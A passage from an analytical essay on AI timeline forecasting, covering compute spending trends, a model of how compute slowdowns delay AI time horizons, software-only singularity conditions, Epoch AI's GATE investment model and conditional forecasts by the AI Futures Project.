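Her spending path faces a harder test after 2025, when she expected spending on the largest run to grow by only about 41% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs are growing 3.5x a year. At that rate, spending would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to her ceiling around 2029 instead of 2042. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP. That doesn't mean spending has passed her ceiling, which applies to a single training run. Capital spending pays for data centres that train many models and serve customers for years.

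Chip supply is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching the equivalent of two million of Nvidia's H100 chips. However, one supplier's quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic and OpenAI have also increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, which can't last. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold so much of the total that their growth will depend more directly on chip production. Anyone who extends their past growth beyond that point is assuming that chip production will grow faster.

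Crox thought companies were unlikely to spend close to $1 trillion each on data centres unless their AI was already very near human level, so he manually slowed compute growth in his model from 2025 onwards. This slowdown is a forecast of investors' decisions, but it appears in the model only as a lower growth rate.

### Why a range of growth rates is not a decision

Cotra gave the threshold a range of more than 20 powers of ten but used single values for the growth of spending, hardware and algorithms. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, a post on LessWrong, objected that the final probabilities therefore left out her uncertainty about those inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research made the same criticism. The criticism was correct. A range for algorithmic progress that included the true rate would have put more probability on early dates,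 and might have alerted readers to how much the forecast depended on that input.

Even a range would not have shown a government what a law could achieve. Suppose a modeller gives equal chances to spending that triples each year and spending that stays flat. In the invented example, the milestone arrives after 2.7 years in half the simulations and after 4.8 years in the other half. A minister considering a cap on training runs can't work out the cap's effect from those figures, because the model doesn't specify why spending is flat in the slower simulations.

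The cause of flat spending matters because different causes affect the other inputs differently. If investors lose confidence, companies also have less money for experiments, and algorithmic progress probably slows. If a government caps the cost of a single training run, companies still have the money and can spend it on experiments, so algorithms may improve faster than before. Spending on the largest run grows at the same rate in both cases, but the resulting dates differ.

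Sorting the runs by spending can also give the wrong answer. Spending might stay flat because AI has turned out to be harder than expected, and a careful modeller would then link flat spending to a higher threshold. Say the gap to the milestone is 10,000x in the flat-spending runs and 1,000x in the others. The flat-spending runs take 6.4 years, 3.7 years longer than the rest. That difference overstates how much a spending cap would delay the milestone, because a cap doesn't make AI harder to build. With the gap held at 1,000x, flat spending adds only 2.1 years, and the other 1.6 years come from the higher threshold.

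Statisticians distinguish between observing that a quantity is low and making it low. A distribution over growth rates describes what a forecaster expects to observe. To estimate the effect of a decision, the modeller has to specify who acts and when, change the inputs that the action would affect, and leave the rest unchanged.

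## Measuring how far the date moves when compute growth slows

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a forecast depends on one input. The modeller changes that input, holds the others fixed and reports how far the date moves. A modeller who slows compute growth but lets algorithms improve at the old rate will probably underestimate the delay, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

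In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker make algorithmic progress depend on compute. They estimate how much later AI would reach a given time horizon if compute grew more slowly, for example because investors held back or new data centres took longer to build. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

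### Deriving the rule

The first equation relates time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at 50% reliability, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

E is experiment compute, the computation a company uses for research into better algorithms. λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Economists use an equation of the same form to model research in general.

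Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. More experiments raise this rate, while better algorithms lower it by using up the easy ideas. If E grows steadily, the two effects come into balance, and algorithms then improve at a steady rate:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Halving a growth rate here means halving its logarithm, so half of 5x a year is about 2.2x a year. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition to this steady state. They calculate that algorithms would get halfway there within months because compute is growing so fast.

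To get the growth of the time horizon, they add the growth of training compute to the growth of algorithms and multiply by γ, the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If training and experiments take fixed shares of a company's research and development compute, the result is:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

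Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too, which means F was a power law over that period. If F keeps this shape, time horizon growth will stay proportional to compute growth.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, training and experiments contribute almost equally to time horizon growth. If growth in training compute halved while experiment compute kept growing as before, time horizon growth would fall by about a quarter instead of a half.

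### Testing it on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models that share the same algorithms should lie on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families that each come in several sizes, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran Llama on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's time horizons from its scores on other benchmarks.

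A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 after allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The trend flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of training data to model size fell as the models got larger. Adjusting for this ratio raised the R² to 0.949. Companies probably kept the ratio closer to constant in the models that METR measured.

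Some flattening remained, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better than the straight line, with an R² of 0.972. Although the two fit almost equally well, they give very different forecasts. In the projection for OpenAI, a compute slowdown delays one-week tasks by two years with the straight line and by seven with the curve. Other forecasters expect the curve to bend the other way. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports strong disagreement about whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially as effective compute rises. If it does, the straight line overestimates the delay.

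The test also covers only half of the argument, because comparing large and small models with the same algorithms shows the effect of training compute but not whether more experiments produce better algorithms. That claim depends on the second equation and on the estimate for OpenAI. The trends can't show whether it is true either, because compute, staff and investment all rose steadily together, so their effects can't be separated.

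The framework also gives a rate of algorithmic progress by subtracting training compute's contribution from the growth in time horizon. The best estimate is 3.5x a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

### The projection from OpenAI's spending plans

For their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's compute spending from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. For the years up to 2030, they used the company's own projections, as reported by The Information. After 2030, they assumed compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028 and then slows.

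AI would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, it would complete them seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because AI reaches a given task length later at that reliability, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

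Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and a company's spending plans can change within months. They also released a web tool that converts any path of future compute, entered in FLOP or 2025 dollars, into a path for the time horizon. For paths in dollars, the tool assumes computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

### A worked example

Suppose AI can complete 8-hour tasks and the milestone is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The time horizon has to become 21 times longer, which is 4.4 doublings. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, that takes 31 months. If compute growth halves and the doubling time therefore rises to 14 months, it takes 61 months, a delay of about two and a half years.

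METR's more recent measurements give a shorter doubling time. On the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. The AI Futures Project settled on similar figures in April, with Kokotajlo using 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

| Doubling time before the slowdown | Months to the milestone if compute growth continues | If compute growth halves | If compute growth falls to a quarter |
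|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 31 | 61 | 123 |
| 4.3 months | 19 | 38 | 75 |

With the shorter doubling time, halving compute growth delays the date by 19 months instead of 31. The same percentage slowdown therefore causes a shorter delay when AI is progressing faster.

Errors in measuring the starting point can also shift the date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace, so it shifts the date much less than halving compute growth does.

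A forecaster who cares about real research tasks could misjudge the date by more from starting with the wrong time horizon than from missing a halving of compute growth. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based time horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or nearly 22 months at METR's recent pace. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations had implied. If that is right, its doubling time is longer, and a compute slowdown would delay the date by more months than the table suggests.

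### Time horizons sped up without a matching rise in compute growth

As of late 2026, nobody can test the prediction about a slowdown because none has happened. METR has found no evidence that growth in time horizons is slowing, although its measurements become unreliable well before tasks reach one month in length. OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute growth is still more than a year away.

However, the rule also implies that growth in time horizons can't speed up unless growth in compute does, and the data since 2023 are hard to reconcile with that. METR's doubling time for time horizons is 197 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. Under the rule, compute growth should also have risen well above its earlier rate, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a single rate, 5x a year, for the training compute of leading language models over the whole period since 2020.

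Part of the speed-up may come from how METR measures ability. Leading models' time horizons passed through the easy stretch that Fithian identified, from about 2 to 30 minutes, in roughly 2023 and 2024, so they could lengthen quickly with only a modest gain in ability.

Another possible cause is reinforcement learning, which Kokotajlo thinks companies expanded faster than they can sustain. Epoch AI also found that AI progress had accelerated, but mainly in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically. If a one-off expansion caused the speed-up, the 4.3-month doubling time won't last even if compute keeps growing, and the seven-month row of the table is the better guide.

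The speed-up could also come from AI doing more of the research. That would be a bigger problem for the rule, because the second equation has no term for researchers.

### If AI labour drives algorithmic progress

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute alone limits algorithmic progress. They point out that this excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. A forecaster who thinks such a singularity is likely can't use their estimated delays after it starts.

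Adding human researchers changes their answer only a little. In an appendix they replace E in the second equation with a combination of experiment compute and labour, where α is the weight on labour. The steady state becomes:

growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of labour]

OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6x a year. If α is about 0.67 and hiring continues at that pace, halving compute growth cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

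AI researchers would change the answer more, because their number depends on the algorithms they improve. More efficient algorithms let a company run more copies on the same chips, so AI labour grows at the rate of compute plus the rate of algorithmic progress. Substituting this into the equation gives:

growth of A = (λ/β) ÷ (1 − αλ/β) × growth of compute

With the same values, algorithms would improve 2.6 times as fast as compute grows, compared with about half as fast when people do the research and compute grows 5x a year. Time horizons would grow about 2.4 times as fast as before. In the worked example, the wait would shrink from 31 months to about 13, and halving compute growth would stretch it to about 25. The rule of proportion would still hold, but the slowdown would delay the milestone by about one year instead of two and a half.

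This result holds only while αλ/β is below 1. Above 1, each improvement in algorithms adds enough AI labour to produce a larger improvement next time, and progress accelerates even if compute stops growing. The equation also assumes that labour can partly replace compute, but it may be able to replace more or less of it than assumed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when a software-only singularity would occur in each case. The table applies their conditions to the values above.

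| Can research labour replace experiment compute? | Condition for a software-only singularity | With λ/β = 0.95 and α = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve (β below 0) | No |
| Partly | αλ/β above 1 | No (0.64) |
| Easily | λ/β above 1 | Just short (0.95) |

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which case holds by looking at what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. As compute got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This suggests an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and anything above 1 means that labour and compute can readily replace each other. But as models grew, an experiment close to the size of the best model became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero, which would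 mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and didn't know how much compute each company spent on experiments. They assumed experiment compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. For their check on diminishing returns, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed training took a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, which makes experiment compute nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but figures this far apart make it hard to know whether it did.

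Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that a software-only singularity is about as likely as not, with one occurring in 49% of his simulations. In his model, a singularity requires AI to become able to do more research tasks and to get cheaper to run, and neither can make up for the other. The cost condition is harder to meet. He estimates that each doubling of research effort yields 1.07 doublings of AI labour (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), barely above the 1 needed for progress to keep accelerating. His model leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments could still prevent a singularity.

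The best evidence from 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model.

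In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson points out that growth in labour had accelerated but growth in compute had not. If experiment compute were the only limit on research, the extra labour would have made little difference. METR's findings therefore count against the second equation as Whitfill and colleagues wrote it, at least for one company over one year. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could slow research later. He also suggests that many better algorithms may work only in larger models, in which case algorithmic progress could slow if training runs stopped growing.

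Compute also still appears to limit how much researchers gain from AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. If training compute grows as before, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally, Cotra squares this figure and finds that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. She raises the estimate to about ten times because they have already used up the easy ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x. On these figures, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress, even while compute keeps growing.

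The timing of a slowdown may matter as much as its size. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected slower growth in training compute and human labour to hold back progress, not counting any research done by AI. By November, they and their colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. OpenAI's projected compute growth doesn't slow until about 2028. If the November forecast is right, that slowdown will come too late to delay the superhuman AI researcher and could affect only what happens afterwards.

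## Making investment and chip supply outcomes of the model

The delays in the previous section all depend on a compute path supplied as an input. To calculate that path instead, a modeller has to specify what makes people spend. Forecasters have tried both a rule that ties spending to what AI can do and a model in which a hypothetical investor chooses the spending that best serves a given goal.

### Davidson's spending rule

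Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. In his model, as AI does more tasks, it raises economic output and speeds up research into chips and algorithms. Effective compute then grows faster, which lets AI do still more tasks.

Spending also responds to AI, but only once. Investment grows at its existing rate until AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, a point Davidson called "wake-up". It then grows faster, at a rate he based on wartime munitions production and the fastest past expansions of the semiconductor industry. The model therefore calculates when wake-up happens, but Davidson chose the growth rates before and after it. The rule doesn't reduce spending if AI earns less than investors hoped. Davidson's central settings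 put wake-up around 2034, but the actual spending boom came years earlier.

Ege Erdil, who worked on *GATE*, said in March 2025 on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Close Are We to AGI?* that Epoch AI wanted to replace such rules because, at extreme settings, the simulated investors in Davidson's model made decisions that no sensible person would make. Epoch AI kept the idea that compute automates tasks but replaced the rules with an investor who optimises.

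### How GATE divides the world's output

The first of *GATE*'s three modules turns money into effective compute. Money can go into chips, research on better chips, or research on better algorithms. The stock of chips loses 30% of its capacity a year to breakdowns and obsolescence. Better chip designs improve only new purchases, while better algorithms also make existing chips more useful. The research equations have the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' equation, but their input is money instead of experiment compute. Epoch AI also capped how efficient chips and algorithms can become.

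The second module turns effective compute into automation. AI starts able to do 10% of the tasks in the economy. With default settings, that share begins to rise when effective training compute reaches about 10<sup>30.6</sup> FLOP, and it reaches 100% at 10<sup>36.5</sup>, a threshold that Epoch AI took from Cotra's report. In between, each tenfold increase in compute automates roughly another 15% of tasks. Letting a model work for longer on a hard task can make up for a training run up to about 300 times smaller.

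In the third module, AI and human workers use ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, to produce output. Tasks complement one another, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much the others add to output. At the default setting, unlimited AI labour on a third of all tasks would not double the economy's combined labour input if no worker changed jobs.

A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole world economy, then decides what to do with the output. The planner's budget is:

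L × c + I<sub>K</sub> + I<sub>Q</sub> + I<sub>H</sub> + I<sub>S</sub> ≤ Y

Y is world output, L is the number of people and c is what each of them consumes. The other terms are investment in ordinary capital (I<sub>K</sub>), chips (I<sub>Q</sub>), hardware research (I<sub>H</sub>) and software research (I<sub>S</sub>). Within this budget the planner chooses the path that maximises people's welfare over all future years:

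∫ e<sup>−(β − g)t</sup> × (c<sup>1−η</sup> − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year by default, and g is population growth. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At that setting, doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar to 37% of what it was.

The planner follows a standard economic rule, moving money between the five uses until the last dollar in each adds the same amount to discounted welfare. If another dollar spent on chips would add more than another dollar spent on factories or consumption, the planner buys more chips. The model does not assume a growth rate for spending.

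### What it costs to get chips quickly

Left alone, such a planner would buy an enormous number of chips on the first day. Epoch AI prevents this with an adjustment cost, which makes chips more expensive the faster the planner expands the stock:

I<sub>Q</sub> = Q/(χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × x)<sup>χ</sup> − 1]

Q is the existing stock of compute and H is the compute a dollar normally buys, so Q/H is what the stock would cost at ordinary prices. The rate at which new chips add to the stock is x, so x = 1 means adding as much compute in a year as already exists. The other two numbers set how steeply the cost rises, and their defaults are χ = 4 and a = 2 years. The equation then gives these prices:

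| New chips per year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost, as a multiple of the ordinary price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 30% (enough to replace what is lost) | 2.3 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

Once expansion is fast, chip purchases therefore change much less than spending does. Starting from the 100% row, ten times the spending buys only 2.2 times as many new chips, and halving the spending reduces purchases by less than a quarter. In the invented example at the start, compute rose in proportion to spending. If chip supply is even roughly as steep as in *GATE*, investors changing their minds would shift the date by less than that example suggests, and chipmakers' decisions would matter more.

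But the steepness is itself an exogenous input. Epoch AI based the two-year figure on a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which began production 1.6 to 2.2 years after construction started. It had no comparable measurement for the exponent of 4. It chose 4 because it reasoned that chip production must be harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which the usual exponent is 2.

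Price is also an imperfect stand-in for delay, because the equation lets a buyer who pays enough get more chips immediately. A chip factory begun in December 2026 would start producing between mid-2028 and early 2029, and paying twice as much wouldn't get it running by spring 2027. Shipments can still jump in the meantime, as Broadcom's did in 2026. One likely reason for such jumps is that manufacturers switch existing capacity from other products to AI chips, which they can do only until there is no more capacity to switch.

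Besides chip factories, the bottlenecks include packaging plants, which join processors and memory into a single unit, and electricity for data centres. Erdil told the Future of Life Institute that nobody knows how far extra money can speed up the building of a power plant or a chip factory. *GATE* covers all of this with one cost curve, and acknowledges that electricity and advanced chipmaking could limit growth in ways the curve doesn't capture. A single curve also hides which decisions matter, since a chipmaker decides whether to add a packaging line but a regulator may decide whether a data centre gets its power connection.

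There may also be a limit on the size of a single training run. The *GATE* paper cites Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely restrict training somewhere beyond 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. The model has no such restriction, although its defaults reach that range. Even if algorithms become 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, the default maximum, and developers get the full factor of 300 from letting AI models work for longer, automating every task would take a training run of about 10<sup>30</sup> actual operations.

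### The $25 trillion year

In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025 under default settings, or 24% of world output. Most of the benefits come years later, and much of the money would otherwise have gone into ordinary capital.

A rough calculation shows why the planner accepts this. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. Suppose full automation is 12 years away and extra spending now would bring it forward by one year. If the gain is worth one year of wages, then at a discount rate of 5% it is worth about $28 trillion today, so paying $25 trillion for it makes sense. (This ignores the fact that people will be richer by then, which makes the gain less valuable.)

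Actual investment has grown quickly, but from a much lower level:

| | Investment in AI per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2024 (Epoch AI's starting value) | about $200 billion | 0.2% |
| Actual, late 2026 | approaching $1 trillion | just under 1% |
| *GATE*, 2025, with cautious investors | about $16 trillion | 15% |
| *GATE*, 2025, default | $25 trillion | 24% |

Since spending was still rising in 2026, the default figure for 2025 was at least 25 times too high. The planner multiplies spending by 125 at once. The real increase is much smaller, though still large by ordinary standards. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported in June 2026 that the boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites figures showing that American data-centre investment grew at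 an annual rate of more than 22% in the first quarter of 2026.

Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap. They first assumed that whoever pays for research gets only part of the benefit, which they represented by dividing the effect of research investment by ten. This barely changed the model's investment for 2025. They then added the assumption that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, which lowered investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. They list other possible causes, including the unknown cost of robots, conformism among investors, and fear of regulation or punitive taxes, but admit they can't identify the main one.

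Who captures the returns may matter more than their first test suggests, because the test reduced the return on research but not the return on chips. In the rough calculation above, an investor who expected to keep a twentieth of the $28 trillion would pay at most $1.4 trillion, close to what companies now spend. However, the economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, points out that firms hoping to win a near-monopoly may invest more than is good for society.

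Financing is the other obvious difference. The planner can direct a quarter of the world's output into chips without anyone's approval. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that outside investment pays for most of what AI companies spend, so they have to persuade shareholders and lenders. Erdil observed in 2025 that even the $100 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI forecast for 2029 would be far too little to start the loop in which AI raises output and output pays for more AI. He expected growth in compute to slow by about 2030 unless the loop had started by then, because training runs would become too expensive for investors to keep funding larger ones.

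The model's date for full automation looks much less strange than its spending. Erdil said the default settings give full automation in perhaps 10 or 15 years, or between about 2035 and 2040. This isn't evidence that the planner behaves like real investors, because the date depends on trillions of dollars that nobody spent. An overly high threshold could offset overly high spending, and Epoch AI's range for the threshold runs from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu didn't adopt the date as their own forecast, and favoured 2045 or later in the interview *AGI is still 30 years away*. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions and recommends using them for broad patterns instead of exact numbers.

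Even whether investment rises or falls over time depends on how the modeller assumes AI benefits the economy. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) also calculates an optimal rate of investment in AI, using a model called DICE-AI. If AI only speeds up innovation, the optimal rate falls over time as ideas get harder to find. If AI only automates tasks, the rate generally rises. With both effects, investment first falls and later rises, whereas in *GATE* it surges immediately.

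### An assumed motive instead of an assumed trend

In *GATE*, the planner spends less if a user makes chips less productive or automation harder, so the complaint that spending in these models would keep growing even if AI earned nothing doesn't apply. In this respect, the model improves on both an assumed growth rate and Davidson's rule. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed it, thought it handled the step from AI revenue to new chip factories better than earlier models, although he believed it effectively ignored AI that outperforms people at research.

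The planner still can't decide differently, because the software looks for the single best path once the user has set the parameters. To see what would happen if investors waited two years, the user has to change the planner's beliefs, preferences or costs until waiting becomes optimal, or else add a rule that forbids investment during that time. Epoch AI has explained why someone might spend the money, but its model doesn't leave that choice open.

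An economist could fairly reply that all models of saving and investment work this way, and nobody concludes from them that savers have no choice. Explaining a decision by its incentives can help someone who wants to change it, because it identifies which incentives to alter. But the model can't show what a government could do, because it doesn't include one. Its planner already runs the whole world economy, so it doesn't have to bargain with or obey anyone.

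The choice of motive also contains a judgement, because the planner is assumed to be benevolent but counts only consumption as welfare. Golub notes that AI research could also lead to political instability or the loss of control over weapons, that these harms don't fall on the companies involved, and that slowing down might therefore be good for society. A planner who gave weight to such dangers could choose to build AI more slowly with the same technology. Unlike an assumed growth rate, which anyone can check against Epoch AI's data, an assumed motive can be tested only through the behaviour it implies, in this case a $25 trillion investment that didn't happen.

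A model with endogenous investment should at least allow for a bust, but in *GATE* investors only ever revise their expectations of automation upward. Epoch AI's documentation gives an example in which investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will reach every task. When AI passes the halfway mark, they rule out the first possibility and consider the other two more likely. The true limit in the model is always the highest one that investors thought possible, so they never learn that they were too hopeful. A forecaster worried about an AI crash would have to change this assumption first.

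Taxes are easier to add. A 20% tax on chips would multiply I<sub>Q</sub> in the planner's budget by 1.2, and the planner would then choose a new path. Golub considers taxes and subsidies the most obvious extension and thinks they could shift timelines a great deal. The effect might be limited because the cost of chips rises steeply with the number made, so a tax that halved the money reaching chipmakers would reduce new chips by much less than half. Credit conditions fit less well because the model has no interest rate. A user can raise the planner's discount rate, but that makes people less patient about everything, while a credit squeeze might affect only AI companies.

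A modeller could also measure how investors respond to AI progress instead of assuming what they want. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes estimating how much additional budget an AI company gets, through revenue or fundraising, from a given improvement in its AI. With this estimate, a model could still make spending respond to progress without assuming a planner.

The estimate would hold only while investors' expectations stayed roughly the same. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when they expect policy to change, so relationships measured under the old policy no longer hold. Potlogea and Ho list fear of future regulation and taxes among the reasons for low investment. If they are right, past spending already reflects guesses about what governments will do, and a credible announcement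 could change spending before any law takes effect.

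## Stating a forecast as conditional on policy

Before August 2026, readers couldn't tell whether the AI Futures Project's dates were for what would actually happen or for what would happen if nobody held AI back, and the forecasters hadn't settled the question themselves. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but they had given this little thought, and some had assumed the opposite. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they announced that their forecasts would from then on be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible".

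They think this is more informative than accounting for how likely various levels of slowdown are. Their dates are therefore conditional forecasts, which apply only if a stated condition comes true. An unconditional forecast covers what will actually happen, weighting every possible policy by its likelihood.

The clarification matters most for the late dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after 2085 or never. A reader could have taken that 10% to include the possibility of a lasting international ban. In August 2026 he still gave a 10% chance to dates after October 2070, but the condition now rules out a ban, so that 10% has to reflect doubts about the technology or the model.

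### The November forecast and the model's miss

In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same forecast, they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

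Their main reason for the change was the 1.7x speed-up they had derived from METR's report on Anthropic. Their model had given so large a speed-up less than a 4% chance. A policy condition protects a forecaster only against surprises in policy. The condition about slowdowns therefore doesn't excuse that estimate, because a slowdown would have made progress slower than the model predicted, and progress was faster.

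The updated forecast used the same model and parameter ranges but discarded the simulated runs that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 made the dates later, because most runs that reached 1.7x in November had been accelerating faster than that. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

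Filtering the runs this way also makes the forecast conditional, but on a measurement instead of a policy. The method works well if the model's structure is right. Here the forecasters had considered the surviving runs very unlikely, and they reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong.

Lifland and colleagues hope their condition fails. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If governments and companies did pause, and no such AI appeared in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong, but it could never be tested.

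### What counts as a slowdown

The August and November conditions differ. If a planning authority takes six months longer than usual to approve a power line for a data centre, nobody has deliberately slowed AI, so the November condition still holds. But the August condition fails because development is no longer going as fast as is technically feasible.

The group's earlier condition was longer. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) assumed no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. But they did allow for investors' limits by halving the growth rate of compute from 2029, because they expected companies to have trouble raising investment any faster. They also adjusted their final dates for geopolitics, although the condition had already excluded the geopolitical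 events most likely to matter.

Forecasts are hard to compare when they treat policy differently. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists a 2023 survey of AI academics, whose median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the survey defined it. For the 2047 date, respondents were told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. The paper also lists an aggregate from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, which gave even odds of AGI by 2030. Forecasters on those platforms do better if they predict what actually happens, so they have to allow for regulation.

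The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with the November forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, without attaching a condition. His forecast for the end of 2028 is conditional. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by then. He adds that timelines will lengthen if companies or governments agree to a pause or to pacing, which means deliberately delaying AI of a given ability. Some of his disagreement with the AI Futures Project could therefore be about politics instead of technology.

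A forecaster can avoid much of this confusion by specifying who would have to do what, by how much and by when. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" could become "Before 2028, no government or agreement between companies cuts a leading company's training compute by more than a quarter for longer than three months." The thresholds are arbitrary, but people who disagree about AI could still agree on whether such a cut had happened. Not every conditional forecast can be checked this way. For example, the results of Epoch AI's *GATE* depend on the model's equations and parameter values, and no single event could show whether those conditions held.

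### From conditional forecasts to an unconditional one

Someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what happens without a slowdown. Someone choosing a career, or planning a school system, needs to know what will probably happen. To get the second forecast from the first, they also need the chance of a slowdown and a forecast for the case in which it happens:

P = (1 − q) × N + q × S

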